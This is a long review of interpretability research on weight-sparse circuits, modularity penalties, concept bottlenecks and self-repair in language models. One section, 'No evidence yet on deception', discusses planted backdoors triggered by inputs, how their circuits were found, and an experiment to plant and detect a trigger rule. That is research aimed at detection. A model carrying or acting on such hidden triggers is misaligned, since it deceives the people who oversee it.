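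The team ran similar tests on two other simplifications. In the string-closing circuit, they treated the attention head's query as a constant. In the bracket-counting circuit, they replaced the output of the last MLP layer with a linear function.

| Simplification | Loss added by simplifying | Loss added by ablating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 write copied from layer 2 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 18% |
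| Constant query | 0.000026 | 0.000147 | 18% |
| Linear stand-in for last MLP layer | 0.000058 | 0.000269 | 22% |

In each case, the simple description accounts for about four fifths of the component's contribution. Gao and colleagues reasonably regard the remainder as small, but an average over all text is a poor way to find rare functions. If a component mattered only once in a million tokens, and removing it raised the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats, less than a hundredth of the increase they considered negligible for layer 3.

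Redundancy also appears in models with sparse activations rather than sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. Given a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do next, the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of that probability. When the researchers removed those 11 neurons and kept the rest, the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons or the attention blocks must also have contributed to the prediction. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so it leaves out all the computation in the attention blocks. Dense models also have redundant components, which can partly compensate for an ablation.

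### Why mean ablation is weaker than causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit is supposed to show that the rest of the model is irrelevant to the task. How convincing this is depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. If two values of a node mean the same thing under the explanation being tested, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under that explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on other text shouldn't affect performance either.

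Mean ablation tests a weaker version of the second demand, because it tries only one replacement value, the average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model answers "double quote" when a total is above zero, and the circuit contributes 0.5. Outside the circuit, node X adds either 1 or −1, depending on how the line is indented, and node Y always adds the opposite, so they cancel and the full model answers correctly. Mean ablation sets both nodes to their average, zero, and the answer is still right. But if X and Y each take a value from a different, randomly chosen text, they add up to −2 a quarter of the time, and the answer is then wrong. The full model needs Y to cancel X, but mean ablation can't show this because it removes both.

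In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, the second demand alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The binarisation results show that their circuits meet the first demand only for some tasks. They accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, but argue that this is tolerable. They think mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an unusual combination of averages should harm performance much more often than it helps. They also point to the separate test of necessity.

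Mean ablation does have an advantage over activation patching, a common method that replaces an activation with its value from a paired example. In one version of the task about sets and strings, the two programs in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so patching would not detect the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation erases the name, which shows that the model depends on it.

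### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

Pruning searches a vast number of possible circuits for one with a low loss, so it favors the cases where averages help. The argument that averages rarely help applies only when there is no such search.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this independently by training two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruning them for three language tasks. The main result mostly held up. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found several serious discrepancies when comparing them with the full models.

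One check applied pruning to a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model had to predict "he" or "she" to match a name. In the altered version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no sensible model of English would predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 percent of cases right. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but a small circuit that performs well doesn't prove that the model was using it.

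Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because the head's remaining values were large on names and almost zero elsewhere. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names after pruning. Another detected questions only in the pruned circuit.

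The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. On new sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that circuits found by optimisation can vary with random choices and training settings.

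LayerNorm was again part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, which shortens the vector, and the final LayerNorm then scales up what is left. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can therefore have a strong effect. When Drori held the rescaling at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This change made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another. The OpenAI models use a close relative of LayerNorm, and the final refitting of their outputs can also amplify a weak signal, so their circuits could benefit in the same way.

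Unlike the OpenAI study, however, Drori set ablated nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name, though Drori acknowledges that it might have given more faithful circuits. The results therefore don't show how unfaithful OpenAI's circuits are, and the successful predictions about long lists are good evidence that the main steps of the bracket-counting circuit are real. Drori also stresses that the flaw is in the pruning and isn't much evidence about sparse training itself. Nothing is hidden in this case, since all the sparse model's weights can be inspected, but the extracted circuit is a misleading guide to them.

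In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components reported similar problems in that work. Given enough nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter suggests having an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate in order to maximize the loss. A circuit that survived this test would depend much less on such cancellations.

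It is also hard to tell whether two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple proofs. They listed the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75 percent of its weights at zero, and measured overlap as the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. For attention heads it was 0.666, but it fell to 0.028 when ties were broken at random. Many heads had tied scores, and the method had originally ranked those heads in the order they were listed.

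This weakens the hope that researchers can use circuits in a sparse model to decide which parts of a dense model to inspect, though 75 percent sparsity is far below that of OpenAI's sparsest models. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the two models followed a similar sequence of steps but used different components. Researchers may therefore still be able to learn from sparse models what kinds of algorithm to look for in a dense model, even if they can't use them to locate the components involved.

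### Reading one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task a researcher has thought of, so it can't find functions nobody suspected. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from the weights instead. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where this changed the model's predictions most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions describing those places. One of these functions picks out the words "import" and "from".

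To score a function, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If the function describes the weight correctly, this should recover nearly all the performance lost by ablating the weight everywhere, and keeping the weight only where the function doesn't apply should recover almost none of it. A weight passed if both results were at least 75 percent of the ideal and the function applied to no more than half of the text. Its average score also had to hold up reliably on ten new samples.

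About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the test, as did 9.6 percent in one of Drori's sparse models. Only 1.5 percent passed in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, another small dense model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. On a less strict version of the test, changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed how the four models ranked.

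Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the zeros are trivially interpretable and that, counting them, the great majority of parameters have explanations. That is true but not very informative, because in a model with 99 percent of its weights at zero, it would hold even if nobody understood any of the others.

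Some of the unexplained weights may still be readable, because the functions mostly used one token or its immediate neighbours and couldn't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string". On the other hand, a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's model as a sparse core with a dense output head, which would put a large unreadable component at the end of the computation. Drori's own post instead describes a sparse model trained alongside a separate dense one and linked to it by bridges that the experiments never used. The post mentions no dense output head, so the model is not evidence that computation moved into one.

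### No evidence yet on deception

None of these experiments involved a model with any reason to deceive. There appears to be no published study of whether weight-sparse training makes models deceive more or less, or of whether sparse circuits would expose a planted deceptive behaviour. Gao and colleagues mention deception only as a possible future use, suggesting that a sparse model with bridges to a more capable dense one be trained on a narrow set of examples involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals.

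The nearest work is on ordinary dense models. *SafeSeek* (2026) searches for the circuits behind backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The circuits contained about 2 percent of the components in versions of the LLaMA language model and about 7 percent in versions of Qwen. Run on their own, they reproduced the planted behaviour every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise.

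This shows that planted behaviour can be compact even without sparse training. But the search had a great advantage over a real audit, because the researchers already knew what the behaviour was and how to trigger it. Drori's nonsense task suggests running the same search on a model with no backdoor, as a control, to see whether it "finds" one anyway.

Sparse models might make an unguided search easier because they have far fewer connections to follow. But they might not help much, since a rare trigger would barely affect the average losses that researchers use to decide which components they can ignore. Today's sparse models, which are trained on Python code or children's stories, are probably too limited for anything like strategic deception. They could still learn a simpler kind that depends on a trigger, such as closing a string with the wrong quotation mark whenever a certain variable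 name appears. To test whether sparsity helps, researchers could run an experiment, small by the standards of this field, in which they plant such a rule in a sparse model and a dense one and ask people who don't know the rule to find it.

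## What escapes penalties for modularity, locality and named concepts?

In a weight-sparse model, the few remaining connections can run anywhere, so a researcher has to trace them one by one. Other constraints are meant to produce structure that is easier to understand, such as short connections, separate blocks, or predictions that pass through concepts people have named. Each of these constraints leaves some routes uncovered.

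### Short connections

Most work on locality builds on Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which dates from 2023. Liu and colleagues arrange each layer's neurons along a line, stack the lines, and minimise

loss = task loss + λ × Σ d·|w|, where d = A·|x − x′| + y

Here w is a weight, x and x′ are the positions of the two neurons it connects, y is the gap between layers, and A sets how much sideways distance matters. A similar term covers the biases. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.05 if its connection runs straight up and 0.55 if the connection also runs half a unit sideways.

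Gradient descent often gets stuck with long connections, so every 200 steps or so the method tries swapping neurons within a layer and keeps the swaps that shorten the connections. Like rescaling, a swap lowers the penalty without changing what the network computes, but in this case the change helps the reader by untangling the diagram.

The results are clear on some tasks. For example, when one output depended on two of the inputs and a second output on the other two, the network split into two unconnected parts. The network for addition modulo 59 is harder to interpret. It formed three modules, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence, which the network adds up, so no module can do the task alone even though their wiring is separate. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to majority voters, but if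 one of three reliable voters were removed, the other two would still give the right answer.

Retraining from other starting weights produced many copies of one small pattern, in which three neurons feed into one. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth noticeably altered the later layers, so understanding one of these networks may not help much with understanding the next. In a small transformer that had to infer a multiplier from an example, pairs of neurons encoded the multiplier nonlinearly, and no single neuron fully determined it. A penalty on wiring does little to discourage this kind of encoding.

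The diagrams can also be misleading because they include every weight, but the weakest connections are too thin to see. A hundred connections, each 1 percent as strong as the strongest one, could together carry as much signal as it does. To check, researchers can delete the weak weights and see whether the loss rises. Liu and colleagues did this on a small regression problem, where networks trained for locality tolerated deletion better than networks trained only for sparsity.

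The benefit of locality itself is uncertain. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained five versions of a digit classifier and extracted circuits for detecting circles and straight lines. For circles, the average mismatch between the circuit's output and the full network's was 1.27 with full brain-inspired modular training, 2.34 with an ordinary sparsity penalty and 8.94 with no penalty. For straight lines, the figures were 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12, and the difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. Sparsity seems to account for most of the improvement. Nainani also warns that training might thin out a network so much that all its neurons become polysemantic, but the experiment did not test this.

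### Separate blocks

Penalties for modularity also predate language models' current scale. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes ways to make small networks easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy. A more recent version comes from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, who assign each layer's input and output neurons to equal groups in advance and reward

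C = sum of squared weights within groups / sum of all squared weights

Training minimises the task loss minus λC. With four groups, C starts at about 0.25, and it reaches 1 when no weights connect different groups.

Squaring the weights keeps positive and negative weights from cancelling out. The formula in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) adds the weights with their signs. Suppose a layer has two weights of 1 within groups, and weights of 3 and −3 between groups. The signed formula gives 2/2 = 1, a perfect score, because the weights between groups cancel out. The squared formula gives 2/20 = 0.1.

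Squaring has a weakness of its own, because it makes many small weights count for much less than a few large ones. In the small language model Pythia-70m, two rounds of fine-tuning raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups, leaving 3 percent of the squared weight between groups. There are three times as many possible connections between four groups as within them. If all the weights of each kind were the same size, those between groups would be about a tenth as large as those within, but they would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

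The penalty made circuits smaller. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the circuits for the ten categories had on average 61 percent more weights without the penalty than with it. On handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38 percent. A one-layer transformer trained with the penalty solved modular addition with its groups completely separated, but its internal representations suggested that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

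Golechha and colleagues also say that modularity makes features easier to search for, because a modular layer has room for fewer nearly perpendicular directions. In their simplified formula, a layer of 40 neurons has room for about e⁴⁰ directions (2 × 10¹⁷), while four blocks of ten have room for 4e¹⁰ (about 88,000). But a model that needs many rare features would have to drop some or represent them in parts of the network that the penalty doesn't cover.

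Their test on a language model raises a similar concern. They divided its MLP layers into four modules, left on only one module at a time, and counted how many inputs the model still handled correctly. The main text interprets a chart of the results as showing that most inputs need only one or two modules. But according to the appendix, the chart counts the modules that fail on their own. For many inputs only one module failed, so any of the other three was enough, and the modules seem to duplicate work more than they divide it.

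Another possible explanation is that the attention blocks and the residual stream carried information between modules or did the computation themselves, since the penalty applied only to MLP weights. Switching off all four modules would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered correctly, its answers would not depend on the modules. Training did change something, because every module failed on its own for about 30 percent of inputs in the comparison model and only about 1 percent in the modular one. But this could mean either that each module became more capable or that the model relied less on all of them.

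### Separate wiring and separate work

Even when a network's wiring is strongly divided into modules, the modules may not specialise in different tasks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if the two were either both odd or both even, and the other digit if they were not. Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other half a single bit.

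Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measure structural modularity as Q = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the network's two halves that exist. The maximum Q is 0.5. At Q = 0.35, where p is about 18 percent, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 1 percent, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. They add that specialisation in this set-up also requires an environment with separable features, and that it varies over time.

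One alternative is to constrain the function directly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a penalty on how much one group of neurons' activity reveals about another's. In a memory task with two independent channels, the penalty led neurons to specialise instead of mixing the channels. Their function specialised before their wiring did. The tasks were simple, though, and the researchers had fixed the two groups in advance.

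Functions can also be separate in a network whose neurons all look mixed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which damage to one part of a network harms only one task and damage to another part harms only a different task. In a recurrent network trained on several cognitive tasks, their index of dissociation was 0.00 when they ablated sets of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the activation space and ablated directions instead, and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. A modularity penalty might only line up existing modules with the neurons in such a network. That would still make the network easier to interpret, but it wouldn't show that the penalty had separated any functions.

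Evidence for modularity in large language models is mixed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in six models across 46 tasks. Ablating the neurons most selective for a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. But Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, found that only one of six groups of experts in Command A+ was a robust module. Ablating the Spanish experts seemed to affect only Spanish on one set of texts but also harmed Arabic on another. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they examined different units. However, on/off tests like the one by Golechha and colleagues need the same checks across datasets and metrics.

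Newer training methods for modularity need not reduce performance. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a method that uses gradients from different subject areas to sort a dense language model's parameters into shared and specialised modules. The method improved the model's predictions. The paper's measures assess whether modules specialise and match subject areas, so even when the scores are good, a researcher still has to work out what happens inside each module.

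### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. An encoder scores an input on concepts that people have labelled, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and a second stage, the head, predicts the answer from those scores alone. Training typically minimises

total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the human labels. The design dates from 2020. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues described its main weakness, leakage, in which the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), meaning that the predicted concept ĉ contains more information about the answer y than the true concept c does.

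Suppose a model has to distinguish zebras from tigers and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so a model that used only the concept's true value would have to guess. But the encoder could give zebras a score of 0.99 and tigers 0.97, and the head could then classify every animal correctly with a threshold of 0.98.

Compared with a score of 1 for both animals, this raises the average concept loss by only 0.02, while the answer loss falls from 0.69 to nearly zero. Leaking would lower the total loss even if λ were 20. The concept predictions would still look perfect, since both scores round to "striped". This is a form of displacement because, as with rescaling, a later stage amplifies a difference too small to attract attention.

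*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a stranger example of a real leak, in which a model predicts that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy may never notice it. Researchers can test for it by giving the head only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If the head still predicts the answer well, the concepts are leaking.

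*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two other tests. One retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer. High accuracy must then come from leakage. The other replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. In the zebra example, both scores would become 1, and accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 percent. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its head read continuous scores, while the new design showed no sign of leakage on either test.

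The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, as *hard* concept bottlenecks do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on information. In the zebra example, the model tells the animals apart using only the leak, so rounding would remove the leak and leave the model unable to distinguish them. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), binary concepts still leak, though less. A model could leak information through its errors, for example by labelling some tigers as unstriped.

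Measures of leakage can also miss information that bypasses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run of each, by how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score had 0.098, which fits the expectation that richer representations leak more. ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

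### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage can be useful when the list of named concepts leaves out something the task needs. *Concept frustration* (2026) explains that a bottleneck may lose accuracy if the answer depends strongly on unlabelled concepts. Many designs therefore add a bypass, or residual, that carries unlabelled information directly to the head. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy, but also treats it as a direct route for leakage.

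A bypass also makes a model harder to correct. If a user changes the score for "striped" from 0 to 1, the residual may still contain evidence for the old value. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) addresses this by learning how the residual varies with the named concepts. In a simple version, if a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with a residual variable, raising the concept by 2 raises that variable's expected value by 1.2. The paper's models predicted better than competing designs on tasks with incomplete concepts, and corrections still worked. But a correction affects only the part of the residual that depends on the named concepts. The rest remains unlabelled, and the head can still use it.

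### Language models built on concepts

Until recently, concept bottlenecks were mostly used to classify images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked words. The team at Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. A concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer that chooses words.

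The module divides the transformer's final representation into known concepts, unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual. A word's logit, the score that determines its probability, is then exactly

logit = sum of concept contributions + residual contribution

This makes it possible to measure how much of the output bypasses the concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that as models grew, more of the prediction went through concepts rather than the residual. But the unknown concepts also lack human labels, so the residual alone understates the unlabelled part of the prediction.

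The share of a word's logit that comes from concepts can also be a poor guide to what decided the output. Suppose one word gets 3 from concepts and 2 from the residual, and a rival gets 4 from concepts and nothing from the residual. The first word wins by 5 to 4, and concepts account for 60 percent of its logit, but without the residual the rival would have won by 4 to 3. To detect such cases, researchers would need to remove the residual and count how often the chosen word changes.

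With the residual in place, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The team found that the concept module added a small overhead that stayed constant with scale. This overhead is much smaller than that of weight sparsity, but the module also constrains much less of the model, since it has only about 4 percent of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

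They also acknowledge that a concept's label may be incomplete. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender, and the calculation of its effect on the output would still be exact. Even if the label were complete, a user could learn that "sports" made a word more likely without learning how the transformer determined that the passage was about sports.

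## Do language models keep backup copies of a computation?

Much of the evidence so far, from sparse circuits to separate modules, comes from ablation, which tests whether a component matters by removing it and checking whether the output changes. This test fails when two components can do the same job, because removing only one may leave the output unchanged.

Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit of the right word, and component B, later in the network, adds 2 only if A hasn't done so. Removing A alone doesn't change the logit, because B then adds the 2, and neither does removing B alone, because B wasn't adding anything. Removing both lowers the logit by 2. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

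A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right word, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the component and let later ones respond. If the ablation removes the whole direct effect, then

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Component A has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0, so its self-repair is 2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a less extreme example. An attention head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

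Self-repair can happen without a backup. In another of their examples, one component adds, say, 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the first one's job. Ablating only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays the same if that component is an idle backup and rises by 0.7 if it opposes the first.

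### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across backups while studying how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a particular kind of sentence. One example starts with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

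In the circuit the researchers found, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this information to steer attention away from "John". Three "name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads were now copying the name. The researchers picked the eight of these heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

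These heads weren't exact copies of the name movers. Before the ablation, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly copied "John".

Running a circuit on its own can't reveal backups like these. A simpler circuit without them performed almost as well as the full model. The omission became apparent only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both, because the model had replacements and the circuit didn't. Even their best circuit, with 26 heads, failed the hardest version of this test, which searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a difference between the circuit and the model. Removing some of these sets left the two 3.09 logits apart, so the model probably has more redundancy than the eight backups.

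*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how the backups compensate for the name movers. On its sentences, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was supporting the answer.

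Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads respond to any damage of similar size. Their method removes a chosen set of heads, then ranks the others by how much more ablating each one matters. It ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time when the name movers were removed, but only about 40 percent of the time, no better than chance, when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed. The response is therefore specific to the name movers. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between the method's scores and measured repair averaged only 0.12.

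### The Hydra effect and the role of dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then used resample ablation on one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In one example, ablating the attention blocks in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

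They also found a second response, in which some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Their balance changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from this reduced suppression, which is not a backup computation.

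This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without, would show whether it does. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because nobody ablates a model in normal use, so backups seem to waste parameters. They conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would favour networks that keep working without them.

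### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text like its training data. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, and the same was true in several other model families.

Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

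The first is the final LayerNorm. As in Drori's pruned circuits, it scales up what remains when a removal shortens the residual stream, which ablating a head usually does. If it divides the stream by a scale S before the ablation and S′ afterwards, and nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 reduction, even though no other head or neuron has changed.

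For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where the head helped most, resample ablation reduced the LayerNorm scale 91 percent of the time, and zero ablation always reduced it. Averaged over many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for around 30 percent of the direct effect lost when a head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda treat this average as a rough indication because the ratio can be extreme on individual tokens and they had to cap it between 0 and 100 percent.

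The second mechanism involves a few neurons in later MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that contributed most to the repair. It usually had a negative direct effect, which became less negative after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, because the neuron had been erasing part of the head's contribution and now erased less. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The most helpful neurons varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

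Rushing and Nanda also tentatively suggest that backups may exist because each layer corrects whatever error remains in the stream's current estimate of the answer. On this view, several heads can copy names, and a later one does so only if no earlier head has. This fits their observation that the backup name movers also copy names on other text, where they aren't replacing another head. But the explanation doesn't fit every head, since induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, didn't seem to be repaired.

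### Is repair only a release of opposition?

Removing a component and measuring the response gives only two data points, which can't show whether another component switches on when the first one fails or always responds in proportion to it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the first component's activation in steps to find out. They argue that much of what looks like self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed one.

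Researchers studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a statement was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer.

The researchers express any change to a core neuron as a dose, λ. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of λ sets the activation to 4 + 2λ. A dose of 1 leaves it at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the statement were false.

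Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, is therefore a dose of −2 in this example. This makes the statement look even more false to the rest of the network than a real false statement does, rather than removing the neuron's information about the answer. The dose also varies between pairs of statements, so an experimenter who sets a neuron to zero unintentionally gives a different dose each time.

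Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. They did this by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and seeing how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Between doses of 1 and −1, they found that roughly

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

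One neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, which counts against the right answer. It contributes −0.39 at a dose of 0 and almost nothing at −1. Reducing the core's signal therefore makes this neuron less harmful, which would look like repair in an ablation study, but the neuron never substitutes for the core within this range of doses.

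The researchers tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. That proportion may not hold for other components, because they chose ones whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the response is slightly curved, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1. The evidence therefore supports a gradual response more than an exactly linear one, and a gradual response counts against a simple switch.

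Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten later heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit by changing the outputs of two name movers. Seven heads, including five backup name movers, followed the law, all with a negative γ. The strongest response by far (γ = −0.89) came from a head that *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found mainly suppresses copying. The strongest backup name mover had a γ of only −0.13. The researchers conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

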